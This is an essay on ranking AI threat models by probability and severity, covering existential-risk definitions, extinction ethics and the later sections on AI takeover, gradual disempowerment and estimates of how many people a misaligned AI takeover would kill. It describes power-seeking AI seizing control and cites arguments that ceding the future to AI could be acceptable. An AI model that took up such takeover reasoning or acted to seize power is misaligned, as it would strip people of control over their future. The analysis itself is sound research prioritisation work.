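# Weighting AI threat models by severity as well as probability

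## How a ranking of threat models combines probability and severity

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Terrorists might use an AI model to help make a pathogen, AI systems might seize power from the people who built them, or a government might use perfectly obedient machines to stay in office forever. Money and skilled people are too scarce to work fully on every threat, so funders and researchers have to decide what comes first. To do that, they need to know how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Severity is harder to judge than probability because it depends partly on how much one thinks a good future is worth.

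Engineers have long combined probability and severity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many product-safety standards build on, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to AI. AI companies do not yet combine the two carefully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework 9 per cent for its risk modelling and criticised the company for explaining very little about how it arrives at either probability or severity.

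### Threat models and alignment agendas

A threat model is an account of how AI development leads to a particular harmful outcome. In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Shah divides such an account into a development model (how people come to build a powerful AI system) and a risk model (how that system then leads to catastrophe). Many familiar worries include only one of the two. The worry that a machine maximising a fixed objective will gather power and resources is only a risk model. It suggests remedies, such as milder optimisation or learning the right objective from human behaviour, but nobody can judge how likely the machine is without an account of how anyone would build it. The prediction that language models will grow into general AI is only a development model. People can argue about its likelihood, but there is nothing to fix until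 someone explains what goes wrong. In Shah's own candidate, which has both parts, developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills. The world then changes, perhaps through a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want.

(In computer security a "threat model" usually involves an adversary who means harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term for that reason, since some AI risks have no clear attacker. Alignment researchers use it in the wider sense.)

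An alignment agenda is a programme of technical research meant to make one or more threat models less likely or less harmful. Shah lists interpretability (here, checking inside the network that it has learned the right concepts) and adversarial training (searching for cases where the system generalises badly) as ways to address bad generalisation. Most agendas affect several threat models to different degrees. For example, interpretability might help a lot against an AI system that hides its aims but do almost nothing about a dictator whose AI is doing exactly what the dictator asked.

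The development half of a threat model informs the probability, and the risk half suggests which research might help. Neither half shows how bad the outcome would be. Shah's diagram ends in the word "Doom". *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey that DeepMind alignment researchers wrote to help them choose between projects, covers only routes by which misaligned AI leads to existential catastrophe. This scope is fine for comparing routes to the same outcome but doesn't help when the outcomes differ.

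### The outcomes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the category of existential risk for risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, which can be extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord's examples of the second kind are a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and one permanently stuck in a terrible form. Ord deliberately excludes even terrible new dark ages if humanity could recover from them.

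Four outcomes account for most of the disagreement about AI.

Extinction means that no living humans remain. In one scenario, AI systems with goals their developers never intended gain control of enough industry to manage without people, then release a pathogen designed to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. An extinction scenario therefore has to explain what happens to the survivors.

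Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose influence over their future for good. Institutions might hand one decision after another to AI systems that seem more reliable than officials. Each handover could be sensible in itself, yet eventually there might be no realistic way to take the decisions back. People could be numerous and rich throughout. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a grimmer version in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control and conserves *Homo sapiens* roughly as people conserve giant pandas.

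Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. In flawed-value lock-in, AI that faithfully does what its makers or users want locks in mistaken values. For example, a ruling party might order its AI systems to police, censor and teach according to party doctrine, and the systems might do so competently and indefinitely. Research on making AI obedient doesn't obviously help here, because the systems are already doing what they were told to do.

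A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster, however large, after which civilisation can regain its former prospects. For example, terrorists might use an AI model to make a pathogen that kills fifty million people, and the world's institutions might recover over the next few decades. Chin counts several million deaths as catastrophic and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks.

These four types don't cover every outcome; an irreversible collapse with survivors is another possibility. Whether an outcome is permanent is a separate question from how much damage it does at first. Two disasters with the same death toll can belong to different types if only one also destroys the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild.

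### The benefit formula

Let *p*(*i*) be the probability of threat model *i*, and let *s*(*i*) be its severity weight, the share of the value of a reference future that the outcome destroys. Let *r*(*a*,*i*) be the proportion by which a fixed amount of work on agenda *a* cuts the risk from threat model *i*. The benefit of that work is then

$$B(a)=\sum_i p(i)\times s(i)\times r(a,i)$$

Multiplying the first two factors, probability and severity, gives the expected loss from a threat model. The two threat models below have invented numbers, and each has one agenda that addresses only that threat model.

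| | *p* | *s* | Expected loss, *p* × *s* | *r* | Benefit, *p* × *s* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic, recoverable | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 20% | 0.0004 |
| AI takeover | 2% | 0.9 | 0.018 | 1% | 0.00018 |

AI takeover means that AI systems acting against human intentions gain effectively all power. Takeover can lead to different outcomes, so its weight has to be an average of theirs. If half of takeovers killed everyone (weight 1) and half left people alive but powerless (weight 0.8, say), takeover would get a weight of 0.9.

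The pandemic is five times as probable as the takeover, but the takeover's expected loss is nine times as large. The two expected losses would be equal if the pandemic's severity weight rose from 0.02 to 0.18. The takeover therefore ranks first whether a recoverable pandemic is assumed to destroy a fiftieth or a twentieth of what is at stake, but the pandemic ranks first if it is assumed to destroy a fifth.

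The last two columns reverse the order again. If a unit of work on safeguards against misuse cuts the pandemic risk by a fifth, and a unit of work on interpretability cuts takeover risk by a hundredth, the safeguards do about twice as much good. Research priorities therefore depend on how far work can reduce each risk, as well as on its probability and severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, ranked risks by perceived danger and acknowledges that it left out how far anyone could reduce them. It adds that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation may call for a different response, such as restricting deployment.

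### Choosing a reference future

A severity weight is a fraction, and a fraction needs a denominator. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, supplies a natural one by identifying the value of humanity's future with whatever the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Put extinction at zero, let *V* be the value of the reference future and *v*(*i*) the value of the world after outcome *i*, and the weight is

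$$s(i)=1-\frac{v(i)}{V}$$

Extinction has a severity of 1, and anything worse scores above 1. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) uses the same kind of scale for non-extinction disasters and calls its steps "units of extinction".

*V* could still describe the best future humanity could reach, or the average future people can expect if none of the listed outcomes happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, observe that Bostrom's definition compares outcomes with the most optimistic potential. The choice can change a ranking. Suppose the best future is worth 100, the average one 40, and a world of locked-in flawed values 20. Lock-in then gets a weight of 0.8 measured against the best future and 0.5 measured against the average one. If lock-in has a probability of 3 per cent and extinction 2 per cent, lock-in has the larger expected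 loss on the first scale (0.024 against 0.02) and the smaller on the second (0.015 against 0.02).

For ranking research the average future is the better choice. Preventing a lock-in doesn't deliver the best possible world. It delivers whatever was going to happen otherwise, and the benefit of the research is the distance between those two. (Someone who expects the future to be nearly ideal if it avoids disaster can use either scale, since the two then coincide.)

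A severity weight also combines how bad the harm is with how long it lasts, which one might prefer to look at separately. If value builds up evenly over time, a world that is 5 per cent worse throughout its history and a world that is 50 per cent worse for the first tenth of its history both get a weight of 0.05. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plots the two separately for twelve loss-of-control scenarios, with severity on one axis, persistence on the other, and economic impact as a stand-in for both.

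Forecasting cannot settle *v*(*i*) and *V*, because they depend on moral views. If the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, early extinction is an enormous loss, because it prevents nearly all of those people from existing. Greaves notes that the badness of extinction is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and that views which put a very high priority on reducing suffering are less likely to count extinction as bad at all. On some of these views *V*, measured from extinction, is close to zero or negative, so dividing by it gives meaningless results. Greaves accepts that people who hold them would need a different benchmark. A published weight for disempowerment or lock-in therefore means little unless its author states both the reference future and the moral view behind it.

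### The severity judgement inside "existential risk"

Many estimates of AI risk give a single probability of existential catastrophe, with no explicit severity weights. Ranking threat models by that probability still weights them by severity, because it is equivalent to using the formula with *s* = 1 for every outcome that counts as an existential catastrophe and *s* = 0 for every other outcome.

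According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument about power-seeking AI into six claims, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get about 5 per cent by 2070. The fifth claim is that misaligned power-seeking permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. The sixth claim is at least partly a value judgement, but Carlsmith assigns it a probability and multiplies it with the others.

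The boundary of the category is also vague. Greaves considers definitions on which an existential catastrophe destroys "a large fraction" of the future's expected value, and suggests that a cut-off of 90 per cent would work but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. An outcome that destroys 60 per cent would count in full under the 50 per cent cut-off but not at all under the 90 per cent one. Flawed-value lock-in could easily fall between the two. Two researchers who agree on every forecast and value could therefore report quite different levels of existential risk if they chose different cut-offs.

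Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise a related problem, using the example of a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, and this one might not be permanent. Yet it would be odd to exclude the regime, since the reasons for avoiding it are the same as for a permanent loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that "potential isn't binary" and define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value. If the chance of escape is 10 per cent, and life under the regime is worth almost nothing, the takeover destroys about 90 per cent of the expected value at once. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. This definition handles uncertain permanence, but it still needs a threshold for how large a loss counts.

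There are still reasons to treat existential catastrophe as a separate category. Ord's is that existential catastrophes allow no second chances, so societies cannot learn to handle them by trial and error. And if nearly all realistic futures are either close to worthless or close to ideal, weights of 0 and 1 are good approximations. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, makes most sense under that assumption.

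### Where the formula stops working

If at most one of the listed outcomes can happen, and the reference future follows when none does, the expected value of the future is *V* × (1 − Σ *p*(*i*)*s*(*i*)). When work lowers each probability by the proportion *r*(*a*,*i*) and the freed probability goes to the reference future, the expected value rises by *V* times the benefit formula. The formula is exact under these conditions, but real cases depart from them in several ways.

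Sienicki and Sienicki stress that their endpoints may occur together. A regime's locked-in ideology could well lead to human extinction later, so adding the expected losses from lock-in and extinction would count much of the same lost future twice. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies between events.

Preventing one bad outcome can also make another more likely. If research halves the 2 per cent takeover risk in the table, but half of the worlds spared a takeover then fall into a flawed-value lock-in with a weight of 0.5, the formula gives a benefit of 0.009. The true benefit is 0.0065, because the spared worlds still lose a quarter of their value on average.

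The problem is worse when humanity has to survive several large dangers. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) considers two independent catastrophes with survival probabilities of 4 per cent and 40 per cent. Because humanity has to survive both, the probabilities multiply, giving an overall survival probability of 1.6 per cent. Raising the first probability to 9 per cent lifts overall survival to 3.6 per cent, while raising the second to 80 per cent lifts it only to 3.2 per cent. A formula that adds up cuts in risk would wrongly prefer the second option, by 40 percentage points to 5. In the paper's experiments, people spread a budget too evenly and gave too little to the deadliest risks.

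For smaller risks the error is modest. In an online exchange about the paper, Elga considered two risks with survival probabilities of 90 and 99 per cent. A small increase in the first probability is worth 10 per cent more than an equal increase in the second. At 80 and 99 per cent the difference is about 24 per cent. At 50 and 99 per cent, by the same arithmetic, it is 98 per cent, so anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 50 per cent should value reducing it by one percentage point nearly twice as much as reducing a separate 1 per cent risk by the same amount.

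Large reductions in risk cause a similar problem on the research side. Two agendas that would each halve a risk would together remove three quarters of it, not all of it, if they work independently. The formula works for deciding where the next small amount of effort should go. For dividing a whole budget, Elga and colleagues suggest comparing complete allocations, each with an estimate of how much it would reduce overall risk.

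## Why extinction is weighted above disasters that leave survivors

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the gap between the last two was "very much greater" than the gap between the first two, though he expected most people to think the opposite, since the 99 per cent war already accounts for nearly all the deaths.

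With about eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion and extinction only another 80 million. Parfit's claim therefore has to rest on people who haven't been born yet. It needs three premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Those people's lives count morally, even though they may never exist.
3. Extinction rules out all of those lives, whereas a war with survivors leaves most of them possible.

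Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes what it calls a conservative scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That amounts to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If a war kills 99 per cent of people but the survivors recover fully, and every life counts equally, the war destroys less than a millionth of that future. Even if it were certain, such a war would therefore be a smaller expected loss than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

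### The numbers in "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom had used much larger numbers in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is about the cost of settling space late. The local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10^13 stars. If the energy of each star could run 10^25 human minds on computers, every century of delay would lose about 10^38 lives, or 10^29 a second. A utilitarian might conclude that humanity should hurry. Bostrom concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years costs less than 1 per cent of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe costs nearly all of it. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the cost of extinction itself, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom's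 title refers to the cost of delay.)

### Whether possible people count

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting the welfare of everyone who might ever live. Person-affecting views reject that, and suffering-focused views may even reverse it.

Most people don't share Parfit's ranking of the gaps. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and extinction. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent of the British sample and 19 per cent of the American sample thought the gap between the second and third was larger than the gap between the first and second. The shares rose to 50 and 39 per cent when participants were reminded that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77 and 67 per cent when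 the scenario promised survivors a far better world than today's. Many people who disagree with Parfit were apparently thinking about the victims and not about the long run. But half of the British participants still disagreed after the reminder, so failing to consider the long run can't be the whole explanation.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance in questions about priorities. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. In a later experiment, the researchers first asked some participants about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants still ranked extinction about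 the same relative to health care, education and other issues.

Some reasons for thinking extinction uniquely bad don't depend on counting future lives. Extinction would end art and science, and everything earlier generations were trying to build would be lost. These reasons support giving extinction a high weight, but hardly a million times the weight of a war that kills 99 per cent of people.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

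The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count but disputes the numbers used to value reductions in existential risk. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) starts from Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That figure comes from multiplying the risk reduction, 10^-8, by 10^16 future lives, which gives 10^8.

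Thorstad argues that the first mistake is to confuse cumulative risk with period risk. Bostrom's calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. But to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six. People alive now can perhaps reduce the risk in their own century and a few after it, but have little control over the next ten million centuries.

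The second is to ignore background risk. Someone who prevents one extinction leaves humanity exposed to all the others. *High risk, low reward*, another of Thorstad's papers, works this out with a simple model that it credits to Ord. Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the world is then

$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

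At an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the world is worth 999 centuries of human life, compared with four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent.

In Bostrom's conservative scenario, a billion people live in each century. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, getting safely through this one is worth five billion lives, counting the billion in this century and the four billion expected afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 50 lives in expectation, rather than a hundred million. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a century, the same reduction would save 10,000.

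This model has the odd implication that pessimists about future risk have less reason to prevent extinction now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century as when it is 20 per cent. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life.

In the same model, persistent background risk makes Parfit's 99 per cent war look much worse relative to extinction. Suppose the war wipes out the value of two centuries, after which civilisation recovers completely. If background risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the war has a severity weight of 0.002. If the risk is 20 per cent, the weight is 0.36, because those two centuries are a large part of the future humanity could expect to have.

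Thorstad also applies the point to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's (2017) estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 per cent. On their most favourable assumptions, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. Adding a 20 per cent background risk raises the cost to $50. If the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $250, more than Thorstad's figure of roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

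The third mistake is to assume that a planet will support as many people as it could. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Geruso and Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. That would also make the difference in severity between Parfit's wars smaller. If 25 billion people are still to come, a war that kills 7.92 billion destroys about a quarter of all present and future lives, not counting the children the dead would have had.

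Settling space might make the future much larger, but Thorstad argues that population growth still matters there. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and preventing extinction beats global health work if extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century for preventing extinction to come out ahead.

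### The time of perils

Ord answered some of this in comments on the forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He argued that Bostrom's sum requires only a small chance that risk eventually falls very low for other reasons, not that anyone today make the next billion years safe. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years, so extremely low extinction rates are possible. Ord agrees that if risk stays high, the value of preventing extinction falls from "overwhelming" to "large", but he thinks that assuming it will stay high is the more contentious view.

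The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that risk is high now but will soon drop to a low level. If it is true, surviving this century gives humanity a chance of reaching a long and safe future. Suppose the perilous period lasts two centuries at 20 per cent risk each, and the risk afterwards is 0.1 per cent a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the second dangerous century, and if it does, it can expect another 999 centuries. The cut therefore adds about 16 expected centuries of human life (0.02 × 0.8 × 999), compared with a tenth of a century if risk stays at 20 per cent.

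The result depends heavily on how soon the danger passes and how low the risk falls afterwards. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, gives the value of the same risk reduction, measured in centuries of human life.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
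| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The hypothesis is weak because nobody has given a very good reason to expect such a fall. Pessimists think risk is high because people keep inventing more destructive technologies, and later technologies may well be more destructive still. Thorstad considers three reasons why risk might fall. Humanity might become wiser, but advocates of this idea say little about how, or why greater wisdom would cut risk a thousandfold. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued with an economic model. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology, and it assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars seem unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that already controls the Earth.

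Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, relies on it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would get there after escaping a particular catastrophe. Together, these chances reduce the value of preventing that catastrophe by a factor of only 100, which makes little difference if the future could contain 10^52 people.

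Averaging over models restores most of the original argument. Even a 1 per cent chance of Bostrom's 10^16 lives is worth 10^14 lives, or 20,000 times the five billion that persistent 20 per cent risk allows. A critic who rejects this has to be nearly certain that risk will stay high, or refuse to let small chances of enormous futures decide everything. Ord thinks the second would be the better criticism, since estimates like Bostrom's get much of their value from a few extreme possibilities. As a commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog essay noted, the reply also makes the case for reducing risk depend on the assumption that a very dangerous technology, if people use it well, can remove nearly all the other dangers. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept this.

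### Extinction with AI successors

The third premise, that extinction rules out the whole future while a war with survivors doesn't, was never quite true. A 10 per cent chance that the survivors never rebuild anything worthwhile would raise the weight of a war that kills 99 per cent of people to about 0.1. Human extinction also might not end civilisation if AI systems outlive humanity, which is one reason *Beyond Existential Risk* calls extinction neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

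AI systems that killed everyone might go on running factories, doing science and settling other stars, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no one to build anything. Bostrom's definition of existential risk mentions the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could arguably include such machines. It would then matter whether their future was any good.

The severity scale has to give a weight of 1 to human extinction that leaves no successors of value. If the successors' future is worth 40 per cent of the reference future, the weight drops to 0.6. An engineered pandemic that leaves no successors then outranks an equally probable AI takeover that kills everyone but leaves such successors. If the successors create more suffering than happiness, the weight is above 1.

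Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), argues that a utilitarian who values satisfied preferences should count the preferences of AI systems too. Those preferences will probably be satisfied whether or not they resemble human ones, so on this view it isn't clear that alignment research does any good. Barnett suspects that many people assume a future run by misaligned AI would be nearly worthless because they are picturing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. If only experiences matter, a future populated entirely by unconscious machines is worth nothing, and Barnett accepts that his argument becomes much weaker if alignment makes future beings more likely to be conscious.

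Conscious successors may not be enough to make the future valuable either. In a very large future, most of the value might come from beings who deliberately create good lives, and very little from the welfare of workers needed for other purposes. The successors' goals would then matter a great deal, but so would humans' goals, since humans might also fail to use the stars to create good lives.

An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for deliberately handing the future to AI systems that pursue the good. It responds to the worry that the result would be alien to human values by arguing that the default future is likely to be far from ideal and that human values will change enormously in any case. It also suggests a compromise in which current values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Because the argument assumes AI with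 good aims, it is much less reassuring about a takeover by AI whose aims are arbitrary.

The largest estimates of what would be lost in extinction, such as Bostrom's 10^38, already include minds that run on computers. Anyone who relies on these estimates can't dismiss AI successors merely for being machines, and has to argue that they would lack consciousness or want the wrong things. Thorstad adds that digital populations that value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill the available space, so people who want the largest possible population might have reason to protect digital minds even when doing so harms humanity. Someone who cares about humanity in particular, including its families, cultures and unfinished work, would reject that trade and think human extinction just as bad whether or not machines came afterwards.

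## Permanent loss of human control without extinction

AI systems could take over the world and leave everyone alive. People might even be healthier and richer than they are now, but they would no longer decide anything important about their future. Some people consider this almost as bad as extinction, because most of what humanity might have achieved would be lost either way. Others care mainly about whether they and their children survive, so they consider it less severe.

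Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity also loses every realistic means of regaining its influence. Delegation alone isn't enough, since a country that lets AI run its courts and power stations is still in control if it could replace those systems next year. It is much harder to establish that humanity can't regain its influence than that it has lost it, because the former requires a claim about all later centuries. AI systems that don't age and can copy themselves might make such a claim more plausible than it was for any human regime.

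### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power from people who are trying to keep it, but gradual disempowerment requires no seizure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces the concept to Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who start from the incentives of ordinary companies. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Citizens might ask the state to protect their incomes, but the companies are getting richer and can use their money to influence policy and public opinion. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens, because it no longer depends on their work. Economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on human participation, and that dependence would end.

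*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025) for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. This is a lot to assume, because a decline that takes decades gives people time to notice that their governments have stopped responding to them and to act. The reply is that people are losing their means of acting during that decline.

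One can also doubt that a slow and peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost most of its influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret that. Individual aristocrats often lived no worse than before, and many other people gained influence. The comparison supports this doubt only if the interests of AI systems count, as those of commoners did. Aristocrats also kept their legal rights, and later the vote, in a society that other humans ran. Permanently disempowered humans would have such protection only if the AI systems chose to provide it.

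Research that prevents a sudden takeover may do little against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system openly does the job people bought it for.

### Carlsmith's catastrophe premise

The last of the six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate of the risk from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

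The word "realistically" matters because if humanity's potential meant the best future that anyone could choose, a takeover might leave it intact. AI systems in charge of the world could always choose to create a wonderful future, in the sense that Carlsmith could always choose to jump out of a window, even if they were very unlikely to do so. The premise therefore requires a judgement about what AI systems would probably do with their power.

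Carlsmith considers several reasons to be optimistic about that. One is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the same goals because those goals are right. He finds this unconvincing, because a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets better at the game. Another is that intelligent agents might learn that cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to assess, but AI systems much more powerful than humans might have little to gain from being nice to them, and intelligent, strategic humans have committed plenty of atrocities. He also mentions, without going into detail, that the AI systems might be conscious and happy, get what they want, or partly share human values. These possibilities could lower the severity weight enough to make the premise false for anyone who sets a high cut-off for existential catastrophe.

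The premise also covers only *unintentional* disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, particularly if they are conscious and cooperative, and he denies that humans have a deep right to rule over them. He objects to losing control before people understand the choice well enough to make it. On this view, one thing humanity loses in a takeover is the chance to find out what a good future would be and correct its mistakes on the way.

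### How many people would survive a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that a takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people in expectation and would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. He counts only cases in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He excludes AI controlled by a human group, and power that AI systems acquire by trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the bargain. Gradual disempowerment might happen largely in this second way. His broad definition of death includes, for example, rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they become quite different people.

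The estimate has three parts.

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people in expectation, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| AI systems that want to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

Combining the three chances of extinction gives 22 to 24 per cent, depending on how much they overlap, and Greenblatt rounds this to 25. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, about 35 per cent of people die on average, which adds roughly another 25 per cent of the population to the expected deaths.

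Industrial expansion is the largest part of the risk to human life from an AI takeover. AI systems that build factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and anyone still living there would die as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, losing well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste* imply a similar loss, since if ten million years of delay loses less than 1 per cent of the total, one year loses less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers might use only a trillionth.

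An AI system would therefore need only a very slight reason to spare people. It might care about them a little as a result of its training, or expect a reward from someone who does care, such as an alien civilisation it meets later. (More exotic versions involve "acausal" trade, in which agents who never communicate each do what the other would want because they can predict each other's choices.) Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motivation to spare people at about 85 per cent. He first allows a 20 per cent chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough, because the AI system might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, several systems might be racing one another, or saving humanity might be such a low priority that no system does it. He then lowers this to 15 per cent because some AI systems might care much more than slightly. That gives humans a 72 per cent chance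 of being safe from industrial expansion (0.85 × 0.85), which he raises to about 75 per cent to account for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly.

The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent chance that AI systems would care even a little, which is a guess. One reader who followed the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity from 28 to 87 per cent, before the last small adjustment.

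Slight motivations to keep humans alive do less to prevent deaths during the takeover. AI systems only just strong enough to win may need to kill many people to be sure of winning, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. Very powerful systems might need to kill hardly anyone.

### Soares, Christiano and Levin on the same question

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would not leave them alone. It could burn living things for energy. Even if it didn't, they would freeze if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light. Leaving people free would also be a risk, because having built one superintelligence, they might build another. Horses survived the invention of the car because some people like horses, but Soares doesn't expect AI to care about people in a similar way. He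 thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that sparing humanity would take so little that an AI's indifference doesn't settle whether it would kill everyone. Like Greenblatt, he guessed that it would delay the AI by about a month, and he estimated that it would use between a billionth and a trillionth of the available resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild animals, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. Christiano could understand someone putting the chance that an AI would care at all at 50 per cent, but not at 10 per cent. Another commenter added that an AI worried about a rival could assign several superintelligent guards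 to every living person with a tiny fraction of its resources.

Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems. In a war, a delay of a few days to spare humans could make one side lose, even though it would hardly matter to a civilisation as a whole. Soares expects a single system to win too quickly for there to be long wars over resources. He also doubts that whatever an AI preserved would still be human, since even people who love nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

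The two agree that a wholly indifferent AI with complete power would probably kill everyone. They disagree about how likely an advanced AI is to be wholly indifferent. Nobody has yet been able to observe what goals a system with that much power would pursue.

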